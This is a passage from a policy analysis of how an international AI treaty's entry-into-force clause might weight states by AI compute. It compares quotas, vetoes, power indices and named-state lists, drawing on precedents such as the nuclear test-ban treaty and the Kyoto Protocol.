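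The world fleet grew by 37% between 2011 and 2020. AI compute growing 2.6-fold a year would grow by that much in four months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But this growth changes states' shares only if their compute grows at different rates.

What matters is how fast states grow relative to each other. Let *w* be a state's share and *g* the factor by which its compute grows each year. For two states A and B, after *t* years,

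$$\frac{w_A(t)}{w_B(t)} = \frac{w_A(0)}{w_B(0)} \times \left(\frac{g_A}{g_B}\right)^t$$

Suppose A starts with 75 units and doubles each year, while B starts with 25 and quadruples. After two years A has 300 units and B has 400, so their shares are 43% and 57%. A table frozen at the start would still give A 75%.

Actual shares have drifted more slowly. The estimates based on chip location put the American share at 66% to 67% in mid-2025 and 72% in mid-2026. Over that year American compute grew about 2.8-fold and everyone else's about 2.2-fold, so the ratio of American to other compute rose by roughly 30%. At that rate the American share would reach 80% in early 2028, in line with Treasury Secretary Bessent's prediction.

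The next table starts from an American share of 72% and applies this drift over the time each earlier treaty took from adoption to entry into force. The last column shows what would happen if the ratio fell at the same rate instead, for example because other countries started building more.

| Treaty | Years to entry into force | American share if the ratio rises 30% a year | American share if it falls as fast |
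|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 77% | 67% |
| Montreal | 1.3 | 78% | 65% |
| Kyoto | 7.2 | 94% | 28% |
| Ballast water | 13.6 | 99% | 7% |
| Ship recycling | 16.1 | 99% | 4% |

The last three rows are not forecasts, because one year's drift is a weak basis for predicting the next seven, and limits on chip production, electricity and exports could change the trend. But they show how outdated a frozen table could be by the time a treaty as slow as Kyoto took effect. For a treaty as quick as Paris or Montreal, the drift would be about five to seven percentage points, which is no larger than the uncertainty in today's estimates.

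How fast the shares drift also depends on whether the treaty counts compute by ownership or by use. The five largest American cloud and technology companies increased their share of compute ownership by four to five percentage points a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Shares based on use might drift faster towards the states where leading developers are based. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole, and expects this to continue in 2026.

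### The case for freezing

With frozen shares, governments know before they adopt the treaty which combinations of states can bring it into force. Each ratification adds a known amount, and the total falls only if a state withdraws its ratification. Nobody can change the result by opening a data centre later. Frozen shares also avoid a recount of the world's chips whenever the total approaches the quota, which is a large advantage because the data on compute are so poor.

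Governments could still manipulate frozen shares if they knew the date in advance, by rushing chips into service before it or delaying reports that old ones had been retired. The safest choice is a date that has already passed when negotiations begin, such as the end of the previous quarter. Governments adopted the Montreal and Kyoto protocols after the base years had ended.

The main weakness of freezing the shares is that the treaty could meet its quota even if the ratifying states no longer held the required share of the world's compute. The United Arab Emirates had perhaps 1% or 2% of the world total at the end of 2025. If the 23 million H100-equivalents that it seems to have built or planned were all running by mid-2028, and the world total had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, to about 210 million, its share would be 11%. If every other state had ratified by then, a table frozen at the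 end of 2025 would credit them with 98% or more, enough to meet a 90% quota, although they would hold only 89%.

### The case for updating

Updated shares would prevent this, but they would also let growth outside the treaty cancel out new ratifications. Suppose the quota is 75% and the ratifying states hold 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 70%. In the next year, their compute doubles while everyone else's triples. The ratifying states then have 28 million and the others 18 million, so the ratifying states' share has fallen to 61% even though none of them has withdrawn.

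The problem gets worse as the quota rises. To keep the total exactly at the quota, every chip added outside the treaty requires this many new chips inside it:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For each chip outsiders add, ratifying states at the quota must add about 1.2 chips to stay there if the quota is 55%, about 2 if it is 67%, and 9 if it is 90%. If ratifying states had 91% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, outsiders could bring them below a 90% quota by adding just over 222,000. This would cost about $8 billion at $35,000 per chip, the price of Colossus's hardware, assuming each chip equalled an H100.

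A government is unlikely to build data centres mainly to delay a treaty, although it might bring forward sites it already wanted. Ordinary commercial growth is a bigger concern. Chip companies sold about 11 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, so the world was adding 222,000 about every four days. Depending on where those chips went, a treaty close to its quota could rise above it and fall below it several times in a year.

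Updating also rewards some states for waiting. In the example where A starts with 75% and B with 25%, A could at first meet a 70% quota alone. A year later, A would have only 60%, and the treaty would need B as well. B therefore has a reason to delay the treaty until its consent is required, while A has a reason to ratify quickly. B also gains influence by building faster, which is awkward if the treaty is meant to slow a race for compute.

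Updated figures are not always more accurate. A table might change because analysts had found better sales records, even if no chips had moved. Because the American share of world compute is uncertain, somewhere between 65% and 80%, a revision could easily be larger than a year's real change in the share.

### Four rules in between

The table compares several compromises using the two-state example, in which A starts with 75 units and doubles yearly, and B starts with 25 and quadruples yearly. It shows the weight each rule would give them after two years.

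| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| New table each year | 43% | 57% | 100% |
| Fixed at deposit, A first and B two years later | 75% | 57% | 132% |
| Fixed at deposit, B first and A two years later | 43% | 25% | 68% |
| Average of three yearly shares | 59% | 41% | 100% |

With yearly tables, the weights stay fixed for twelve months and then change together. Governments get a stable target, and growth in compute during the year can't change the total. But a state that expects a larger share in the next table has a reason to wait for it. The treaty might also meet its quota the day a new table comes out, even if no state ratifies that day.

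If each state's weight is fixed when it deposits its ratification, the total never falls, and states with shrinking shares have a reason to ratify early. But the weights come from different dates, so they may not add up to 100%. If A ratifies at the start and B two years later, the total is 132%. If B ratifies first and A two years later, the total is only 68%, so a 70% quota would still not be met even though both states had ratified and together held all the world's compute.

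This rule could also bring a treaty into force too early. Suppose C ratifies when it has 45% of the world's compute and D has 20%. D ratifies two years later, when C has 30% and D has 40%. Their recorded weights add up to 85%, which meets an 80% quota, but together they held only 65% on the first date and 70% on the second. The IMO avoided this error in the ballast water case by asking for tonnage data as of the November deposits, instead of keeping an older share for each earlier party.

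A multi-year average reduces the effect of chips borrowed for the reference date, but its weights lag behind actual shares. A three-year average of shares gives A 59% when it really has 43%, while averaging the number of chips instead would give A and B 50% each. Averaging four quarters would deter short-term borrowing with much less delay. Using each state's best year, as the ship-recycling convention does for capacity, would be a mistake for shares because the best years of A and B add up to 132%.

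The most promising compromise is a frozen table of shares that expires. If an American share of 72% rose or fell at the recent rate of drift, it would be 77% or 66% after one year and 81% or 60% after two. The one-year figures are within the present range of estimates, and the two-year figures are slightly outside it. A two-year table would have lasted long enough for the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol to enter into force, but the Kyoto Protocol would have needed four tables.

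An expiry date for the table of shares would give supporters a deadline, as the fixed start date did for the Montreal Protocol, but it would also tempt states with growing shares to delay ratifying until the next table. The old table should stay valid until the new one is ready, or an opponent could block the treaty by delaying the new figures. Existing ratifications would remain valid, and only their weights would change. If the new weights alone pushed the total over the threshold, the treaty's waiting period could start on the day the table was published, so that states that had already ratified had time to prepare.

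## Which states could block entry into force?

If chips are counted by location, the United States alone could block an AI treaty at any quota above about 28% and could meet any quota up to about 72%. China alone could block one only at a quota above about 90%. Drafters can change how much influence China and the smaller holders have, but they cannot remove the American veto without letting a treaty take effect with most of the world's compute outside it.

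### Two tests

The quota *q* is the share of total weight that ratifying states must hold for the treaty to enter into force. A state can block entry into force alone if its share exceeds 1 − *q*, and can meet the quota alone if its share is at least *q*.

When the quota is above one half, any state that passes the second test also passes the first. A separate minimum number of ratifications would still apply, but states with almost no compute could supply them.

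The simplest illustration divides the weight among four blocs: the United States (75%), China (15%), the EU (5%) and all other states (5%). These shares are close to those in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG, which puts the EU at slightly under 5%.

| Quota | Smallest groups that meet it | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50%, up to 75% | The United States | The United States |
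| Above 75%, up to 80% | The United States and any one of the other three | The United States |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | The United States and China, or the United States, the EU and the others | The United States |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China | The United States and China |
| Above 90%, up to 95% | The United States, China and either of the other two | The United States and China |
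| Above 95% | All four | All four |

At a threshold of 55% or 67%, ratification by the United States is both necessary and sufficient to meet the quota, so the other three states have no influence over whether it is met. China's ratification becomes necessary only above 85%.

### The same tests on current figures

Epoch AI's location estimates of 72% for the United States and 10% for China leave 18% for all other states. At a quota of 88%, the United States and China would not be enough, since together they have only 82%. China would not be necessary either, because the United States could reach 88% with 16 of the other states' 18 points. With the illustrative weights, the same quota requires both the United States and China, but no other state.

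| Weights | United States meets the quota alone up to | United States blocks above | China blocks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 75% | 25% | 85% |
| Location | 72% | 28% | About 90% |
| Ownership | At least 71% | At most 29% | Just under 95% |

China's ability to block is the most sensitive to how compute is counted. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, on Epoch AI's median estimate. If a table credited them to the countries that first imported them, China's share would fall from 10% to under 7%, and it could block only a quota above about 93%. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents roughly a fifth of its compute abroad. If the 10% located in China is the other four fifths, counting compute by who uses it would raise China's share to 12.5%, enough to block any quota above 87.5%. A Chinese negotiator would therefore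 have good reason to care more about how compute is counted than about a point or two on the quota.

China would have even less power to block entry into force if compute were counted by owner. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies together. If the American share is 95%, the top of its range, the United States could meet even a 90% quota alone.

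No other state is likely to have more than about 6% of compute by location, so none could block a quota of 94% or less by itself. The EU might be able to if it ratified as a bloc and held more than 6%.

### Measuring influence with power indices

The two tests miss states that are neither necessary nor sufficient but sometimes make the difference. Two standard measures of voting power cover them.

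The Shapley–Shubik index, which the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, considers every order in which the states could ratify. In each order, one state brings the total up to the quota. With *m* states, the index for state *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\text{number of orders in which } i \text{ is pivotal}}{m!}$$

Four blocs can ratify in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Take a quota of 93%. The EU is pivotal only if the United States and China have both ratified before it and the others have not. That happens in two orders:

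- United States, China, EU, others
- China, United States, EU, others

The EU's index is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and the others' index is the same. In the remaining 20 orders, the pivotal state is whichever of the United States and China ratifies later. Each ratifies later in ten of these orders, so each has an index of 10/24, or 5/12. These results hold for any quota above 90% and up to 95%.

The Banzhaf index ignores the order. It counts how often each member is critical, meaning that a group meets the quota with that member but not without it. At a 93% quota, three groups qualify: the United States and China with the EU, with the others, or with both. The United States and China are each critical in all three groups, while the EU and the others are each critical in one. That makes eight critical positions, so the index is 3/8 each for the United States and China and 1/8 each for the EU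 and the others.

The table gives both indices for each range, with Shapley–Shubik first.

| Quota | United States | China | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Above 75%, up to 80% | 75% / 70% | 8% / 10% | 8% / 10% | 8% / 10% |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | 58% / 50% | 25% / 30% | 8% / 10% | 8% / 10% |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
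| Above 90%, up to 95% | 42% / 38% | 42% / 38% | 8% / 13% | 8% / 13% |
| Above 95% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% |

A state's influence is only loosely related to its share of compute. China has three times the EU's compute, but the two have equal influence at a 78% threshold. At 88%, China has as much influence as the United States, which has five times its compute. A higher threshold does not always help smaller holders, since the EU has some influence at 83% but none at 88%.

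Neither index accounts for what governments want. Shapley–Shubik treats every order of ratification as equally likely, but if the EU and the others were certain to ratify early, the ratification that met the 93% threshold would always come from the United States or China. The indices are useful for comparing clauses before anyone knows which governments will be reluctant, but they are a poor guide to bargaining once that is clear.

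### Splitting the last bloc

The "all others" bloc represents more than one government. Replacing it with five states of 1% each changes the Shapley–Shubik results considerably, even within a single range of the table.

| | One bloc, above 90% and up to 95% | Five states, quota of 91% | Five states, quota of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.7% | 48.2% | 35.1% |
| China | 41.7% | 48.2% | 35.1% |
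| EU | 8.3% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Five others together | 8.3% | 3.0% | 8.9% |

At a 91% threshold, the United States and China need one more percentage point, which any of the other six can supply, so the EU's 5% gives it no more power than a small state's 1%. At 95%, they need five more points, and the only alternative to the EU is all five small states together, so the EU has much more power.

The split also changes who can block entry into force. The EU can still block it if the threshold is above 95%, but a state with 1% of the compute can do so only if the threshold is above 99%. The same would be true inside the EU if each member's chips counted only when that member ratified. One parliament's refusal would then withhold much less compute from the total than a refusal by the EU as a whole.

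### What blocking power buys

The simplest thing a blocking state can gain is time. Its developers do not have to follow the treaty's limits until the treaty enters into force, and the state can delay that just by not ratifying. It can also ask for money, technology or an unrelated favour. Before the text is final, it can ask for weaker terms, such as a higher cap on training runs. After adoption, it has to seek concessions outside the treaty text, as Russia did when it secured more generous forest credits under the Kyoto Protocol's detailed rules.

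Suppose a treaty is worth 40 points to the other states if a reluctant state joins, and joining leaves that state 5 points worse off. If the treaty cannot take effect without it, any compensation between 5 and 40 points leaves both sides better off than no treaty. If the others can go ahead without it and still get 38 points, they will offer at most 2, and the reluctant state will stay out. Being able to block entry into force therefore raises the most it could ask for from 2 points to 40.

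A deal is harder to reach when two states can each block the treaty. If each holds out for 25 points, together they demand 50 when only 40 are available, and the treaty fails even though a deal would have suited everyone.

*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) models how high a quota should be when nobody knows which countries will be reluctant to ratify. Each country either pollutes or does not, and one country's pollution lowers every country's payoff by one point. Countries agree on a quota first, then privately learn how much they gain from polluting, then decide whether to ratify.

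In one of Kohnz's examples there are seven countries. Each has an even chance of being a willing country, which gains 4 points from polluting, or a reluctant one, which gains more than 7 and will never ratify. The quota is a number of countries, since all are the same size. With a quota of five, a willing country compares two possibilities, assuming that the other willing countries ratify:

- At least five of the other six ratify anyway. The chance is 7/64, and staying out saves it 3 points.
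- Exactly four others ratify, so its own ratification decides the matter. The chance is 15/64, and ratifying gains it 1 point.

With a quota of five, a willing country can expect to gain 15/64 of a point by ratifying but save 21/64 by staying out, so it has a reason to stay out. With a quota of six, the expected gain from ratifying is 12/64 and the expected saving from staying out is only 3/64, so willing countries ratify. Kohnz finds that the best quota is the lowest one at which willing countries ratify, which here is six. Even with that quota, the treaty enters into force only if at least six of the seven countries are willing, and the chance of that is one in sixteen.

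The result is very different if no country gains more from polluting than the world loses. Requiring every country to ratify is then best if the treaty's failure would harm the reluctant countries enough, for the same reason as in the four-player game.

Kohnz's model implies that making ratification by China or the United States necessary through a compute quota helps only if that government would rather have the treaty than see it fail. If it would refuse anyway, the quota guarantees failure. The model assumes that all countries are the same size and always comply, so it can't be used to decide where to set the compute quota.

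Kohnz finds that when countries ratify one after another, some that are willing to ratify hold back, hoping that later countries will fill the quota. If the quota is at or above the optimal level, total expected benefits are lower than when all countries decide at once. Later countries may also be able to exploit those that have already committed. Kohnz's example is Denmark, which threatened to miss the EU's 2002 deadline for ratifying Kyoto unless it got a smaller share of the EU's emission cuts.

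Denmark's emissions were far too small to block the Kyoto Protocol alone. Its leverage came from the EU's goal of having every member ratify by the deadline. A group of AI powers that promised to ratify together could give its smallest member the same leverage. If the group's members deposited their ratifications on the same day, as four European states did for the chemical-cargo protocol in 2026, at least no single state would be left to go last.

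Kohnz notes that side payments might bring in countries with a lot to gain from polluting, but would also encourage willing countries to pretend to be reluctant. Nobody can easily check how much the United States or China would really lose under a training cap, so both could exaggerate. The US government might not need to pretend. If the president submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, 34 of the 100 senators could defeat it, so securing US ratification would also mean meeting their demands.

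States do not always benefit from waiting to ratify. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models a treaty as a game in which governments decide in each period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership rises over time. Ratifications come sooner if each new member makes joining more attractive to the remaining states, and later if it makes staying out more attractive. Wagner estimates the strength of these effects from the dates on which countries ratified treaties.

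The Montreal Protocol's import bans should have made outsiders more willing to join as membership grew, since every new party shrank the market open to them. An AI treaty that only restrained its members would probably make outsiders less willing to join, because they could win the members' customers. Governments would then have a reason to delay ratifying even without a veto, and a high ratification threshold would add to the delay.

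### Leverage from outside the treaty

A state that can greatly reduce a treaty's value by staying out has bargaining power whatever the entry-into-force clause says. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the treaty were worth only 10 points to the others without the reluctant state. They would then make concessions worth up to 30 points to bring it in. Letting that state block entry into force would raise the limit to 40, a much smaller increase than the original one from 2 to 40.

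China could probably block a training ban even if its compute weight were too small to do so directly. A quota of 55% would let the treaty take effect without China, but not without the United States, which might refuse to ratify until China did because China has enough compute for roughly 19 runs the size of Grok 4's at once.

The leverage a state gets from staying outside the treaty has limits. Outsiders depend on supplies that members may control, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. An outsider also has to keep building dangerous systems to make its threat real, at some risk to itself, whereas a blocking state only has to withhold its ratification. But outside leverage lasts longer, because a state with enough chips can still threaten to withdraw after the treaty enters into force, when the power to block it has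 ended.

The objection to high quotas is stronger for a treaty on common safety standards than for a ban. A state with 5% of the mid-2026 compute stock could defeat a ban from outside, since it would have enough compute for about nine Grok 4 training runs. A veto would therefore add little to its power. Its absence from a treaty on safety standards would do limited harm, but a quota above 95% would let it block entry into force, giving it bargaining power it could not otherwise get.

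### Capping one state's weight

A clause could cap any one state's weight. With a cap of 40 points, the illustrative American weight falls from 75 to 40, and the total falls from 100 to 65. The quota then has to be a share of 65, because even all the states together could not reach 67 points.

| Cap | United States | China | EU | Others | Can the rest meet a 55% quota without the United States? |
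|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 15% | 5% | 5% | No |
| 40 points | 62% | 23% | 8% | 8% | No |
| 20 points | 44% | 33% | 11% | 11% | Yes, with 56% |

Under the 40-point cap, the United States keeps its veto and can still meet a 55% quota alone. The cap also strengthens China, which can block entry into force at any quota above 77%, instead of only above 85%. The 20-point cap does remove the American veto at a 55% quota, but it defeats the purpose of weighting by compute, because the treaty could then enter into force with three quarters of the world's compute outside it.

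A cap is better at preventing one state from meeting the quota alone. With a 67% quota and a 40-point cap, the United States would need at least one partner. The EU would be enough, since their combined weight would be 69%. Drafters could get a similar result more simply by setting the quota above the largest state's actual weight.

### Separate quotas for groups

An AI treaty could follow the cocoa agreement and divide states into two lists, for example one with the United States and the EU and another with China and all other states. It could then require ratification by states with 67% of each list's compute.

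With the illustrative weights, the United States has 94% of the compute on the first list and China has 75% of the compute on the second. Either can block the treaty, and together they can bring it into force. A single quota between 85% and 90% gives the same result but is more sensitive to errors in the data. If China had 10% of the world's compute and the other states on its list had 12%, China would have 45% of the list's compute and could still block the treaty, but under a single quota of 88% it would lose its veto.

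The Chinese and American governments might value that certainty, because neither would be bound without the other. But using two lists would also create more vetoes. A state with 6% of the world's compute could block a single worldwide quota only if it were set above 94%. On a list whose members held 18% of the world's compute, the same state would have a third of the weight and could block any quota above 67%. Governments would also bargain over who belongs on each list, since moving one mid-sized holder between them could create or remove a veto.

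### A lower quota with several large holders

Another option is to keep the 55% quota and also require ratification by at least three of the five largest holders. The United States and any two of the other four would then have to ratify, so the United States could still block alone, but neither China nor any of the remaining three could. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the United States would have 60% of the power and each of the other four 10%. Under a plain 55% quota, the United States has 100%.

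This differs from the whaling convention, which, according to Kohnz, required six ratifications, including those of five named countries, so any one of those five could block entry into force alone. Requiring three out of five allows two countries to refuse, as long as neither is the United States.

This looks like a reasonable compromise for safety standards, because it stops the United States from bringing the treaty into force with only token partners and gives no other state a veto. It would do little for a training ban, because the two extra holders might each have only 1% or 2% of the world's compute and China could still be outside the treaty. Even if the requirement were raised to four of the five, the treaty could enter into force without China.

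The clause would also need a reliable ranking. The first two places are clear, but the estimates for states such as India and the United Arab Emirates are too rough to rank them. An error too small to affect a 55% quota could determine which state ranked fifth, and therefore whose ratification counted towards the three required.

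## Would a list of named states or a plain count do better?

A treaty that needs both the United States and China should probably name them, because on the best current estimates no compute quota would require those two states and no others. A quota suits a treaty that could start without China, and a plain count suits one whose supporters would rather begin early than wait for either state. One nuclear treaty that lists required states has still not taken effect after thirty years because some of them have not ratified it. Another, which uses a plain count, took effect in under four years without any state that has nuclear weapons.

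### The test-ban treaty's list

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies. The table sorts these states using the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT's *Draft Final Declaration* (2025).

| Status | States |
|---|---|
| Ratified (35) | Africa: Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa. Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru. Asia and Oceania: Australia, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam. Europe: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
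| Signed only (5) | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then withdrew its ratification (1) | Russia |
| Never signed (3) | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The test ban treaty lacked ratification by the same nine states at the end of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Kommersant's later summary, *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, also lists them.

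Negotiators chose the 44 with a formula. The list consists of states that were members of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* explains that the formula had to satisfy several governments that insisted on including all five acknowledged nuclear powers and the three "threshold" states, India, Israel and Pakistan. It also had to satisfy others that refused a list that looked arbitrary or contained only those eight.

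The drafters seem to have worked backwards from the names they wanted. On 17 June, one day before the cut-off, the conference had decided to admit Israel and several other states. The requirement to have taken part in the 1996 session kept out Yugoslavia, because governments disagreed about who had inherited its seat. The formula also relied on having a reactor, which is only indirectly connected with testing a bomb, and it gave Peru and Bangladesh the same veto as the United States.

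Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, gives two reasons why governments accepted so many vetoes. Each wanted to be sure that its possible enemies would give up testing at the same time. They had also seen the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required ratification by any 65 states, come close to taking effect without the United States or Russia, the two states with by far the largest stockpiles.

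China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt were among those that insisted the list include every state of nuclear concern. Of these five, only the United Kingdom is a ratifying state today. A government may demand a strict list because it wants a treaty that works, or because it expects the list to fail, and other negotiators may be unable to tell which. The United States opposed the list but gave way, hoping that political pressure would eventually bring everyone in. Most negotiators expected a delay of no more than a few years.

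### What the Article XIV conferences could do

If the treaty has not entered into force three years after opening for signature, Article XIV lets a majority of the ratifying states ask the depositary to call a conference. The conference examines which listed states have not ratified and decides by consensus on lawful ways to speed up ratification. It cannot waive the requirement that all 44 ratify, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV*. Koplow points out that states cannot amend the list either, because the amendment procedure works only once the treaty is in force.

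The first conference met in Vienna in October 1999, and its 92 states unanimously adopted a declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences*. In the same month, the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The 2025 draft declaration proposes regional seminars, coordinators, legal assistance and a contact list of volunteer countries. It also invites the missing states to report voluntarily on their steps towards ratifying. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, with its import bans, the draft doesn't penalize states that stay out.

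The last listed state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. Between 2017 and 2026 the total number of ratifications rose from 166 to 179. The latest was Tonga's (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). Over the same years the number of listed states that had ratified fell from 36 to 35. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant. So a treaty can lose ratifications during a long wait.

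### How much the test ban achieves without being in force

IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, argues that the treaty already works because all its signatories comply. The world has seen fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades, after about 2,000 in the previous five. A preparatory commission has also built most of the monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities certified, and the network detected North Korea's tests.

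The treaty explains only part of the drop in testing. Russia had not tested since 1990 and the United States had not tested since 1992, and the treaty opened for signature in 1996. Lawyers disagree about whether signatories already have a legal duty not to test, according to Carlson (2019). In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. The treaty's on-site inspections could help settle such a dispute, but they are available only once the treaty enters into force.

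If a list of named states held up an AI treaty, as one has held up the nuclear test ban treaty, there might be much less restraint in the meantime. The nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing before they negotiated, whereas AI developers are still increasing the size of their training runs.

### Fifty ratifications and no nuclear-armed state

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. To enter into force, it needed ratification by any 50 states. States adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. It had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то*.

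This treaty's parties have no nuclear warheads, so a threshold weighted by warheads could never have brought it into force. Its supporters accept the nuclear powers' absence because they see the treaty as a way to change what other states consider acceptable. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that joining "sends an important signal to the international community" (*Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York*, The Astana Times, 2025).

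Early entry into force also let the parties start work. They have met three times before the review conference, appointed a scientific advisory group and planned a trust fund for victims of nuclear tests. A nuclear-armed state that changes its mind can join before disarming, but must submit within 60 days a legally binding plan with deadlines for eliminating its weapons, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

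The results so far are modest. Kommersant reports that no signatory breaks the prohibitions, but that the treaty's scientific group found the nuclear powers enlarging their arsenals. The world had about 12,200 warheads at the end of 2026. This record does not prove that the approach fails, because five years may be too short for a new norm to affect governments that reject it.

Having members with money and expertise also seems to matter more for building institutions than entry into force does. The test ban treaty's preparatory commission had a budget of about $128 million in 2016, although the treaty was not in force.

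### The test ban under other rules

The test ban's history allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of rule. According to Koplow's figures, the five acknowledged nuclear powers had carried out 2,047 tests by the time the treaty opened for signature. The United States accounted for 50% of them, Russia for 35%, France for 10%, and the United Kingdom and China for 2% each. India had tested too rarely to change these shares. The table applies several rules to states' actual ratification dates.

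| Rule | When ratifying states met it | Nuclear-armed or threshold states then outside |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 listed states | Never | – |
| 95% of the list, or 42 states | Never | – |
| Two thirds of the list, or 30 states | July 2000 | United States, China, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| States with 45% of past tests | June 2000 | The same five |
| States with 55% of past tests | Never | – |
| Any 65 states | Well before 2017, when 166 had ratified | At least the same five |

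American negotiators had proposed requiring ratification by 95% of the listed states. That would have allowed two refusals among the 44, but the treaty has never had fewer than eight. A two-thirds requirement would have avoided the delay, but only by letting the treaty take effect without several of the states that the list was meant to bring in.

Weighting by past nuclear tests would have removed the vetoes of Egypt, Iran, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and China's too at any quota below about 98%. The United States would have kept its veto at any quota above half. AI compute is similar, since one large holder can stop a treaty even if everyone else is willing to ratify it.

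The dates might have been different under other rules. Russia ratified in June 2000 knowing that the treaty could not take effect without the United States. If Russia's ratification would have brought the treaty into force, it might have waited. Weighting by past tests would also have missed regional rivalries. India would have had almost no weight, yet Pakistan would probably not give up testing unless India did.

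### What an AI list would contain

The closest equivalent to the reactor tables is a list of countries with AI data centres. ITPro reported chips suited to training in the public clouds of 24 countries. If a treaty named all of them, and each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying within a few years, the chance that all would do so is

$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$$

The chance that every named state ratifies would be 90% with two states on the list and 10% with 44. These figures are only illustrations, because real governments influence each other, but they show why the list for an AI agreement should be short.

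A list of states based on frontier developers would be short, but its membership would depend on which developers counted and how the treaty assigned them to countries. It might contain only the United States, or it might also include the United Kingdom or China.

Either list could age quickly. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could become a major holder of compute by mid-2028 if it finishes its planned data centres. A treaty that named the leading states of 2026 could enter into force without it, and nobody could add its name before then unless the text allowed it. A country listed because of one developer would also keep its veto if that developer moved abroad.

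Drafters could write a formula to be applied later, such as requiring ratification by every state with more than 5% of the world's compute in the latest official table. This would keep the list current, but it would need the same compute figures as a quota. The test-ban drafters avoided that difficulty by specifying which editions of the reactor tables to use and then listing the 44 states by name.

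### Why not just name the United States and China?

The next table compares one version of each rule, using the estimates of compute by location.

| | States with 67% of compute | The United States and China | Any 60 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at the start | At least 67%, if the figures are right | About 82% | Could be close to zero |
| Speed | Depends mainly on the United States | Depends on the slower of the two | Probably the fastest |
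| Certainty about whether it is met | Doubtful if the United States has few partners | Clear | Clear |
| Fairness | Influence follows compute | Two states decide | Each state counts once |
| Who can block it alone | The United States | Either of the two | Nobody |

The main argument against weighting is that a list of two named states would have the same effect more simply. A 55% quota in practice requires the United States to ratify. The agreement could state that requirement in one line, and nobody would need to count chips, appoint a panel or argue about a reference date.

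The argument is even stronger for a treaty that also needs China. A quota high enough to require China, such as 91%, would also require half the compute in the rest of the world. Naming the two countries avoids giving groups of smaller holders an unnecessary veto.

Weighting has a real advantage over a list if the treaty's table of weights expires every two years, because the weights then adjust as new states acquire compute. A table frozen in 2026 would miss later growth in the Emirates' compute, just as a list would, although it would at least give the country some weight.

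Supporters of a compute quota can also argue that it avoids singling anyone out. India objected to being named in the test-ban treaty because this might mark it as a problem state. Other governments worried that naming the nuclear powers would reward them with special status for having built the bomb. Koplow notes that treaties usually borrow a roster made for some other purpose instead of choosing names directly. A compute quota is even more neutral, but every negotiator would know which states a 91% quota was meant to require. The wording might matter more to a legislature, which could find a general rule easier to accept than a clause that visibly let a rival decide when the legislature's own country was bound.

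A third reply is that a quota could let a treaty start without one particular state if compute became more widely spread. The United States' share would have to fall from 72% to 45% before other states could meet a 55% quota without it. This would take more than four years even if the ratio of American to other compute fell as fast as it has recently risen. A 67% quota can already be met without China. Whether that is an advantage depends on the treaty, because safety standards could do some good without China but a ban on large training runs probably could not.

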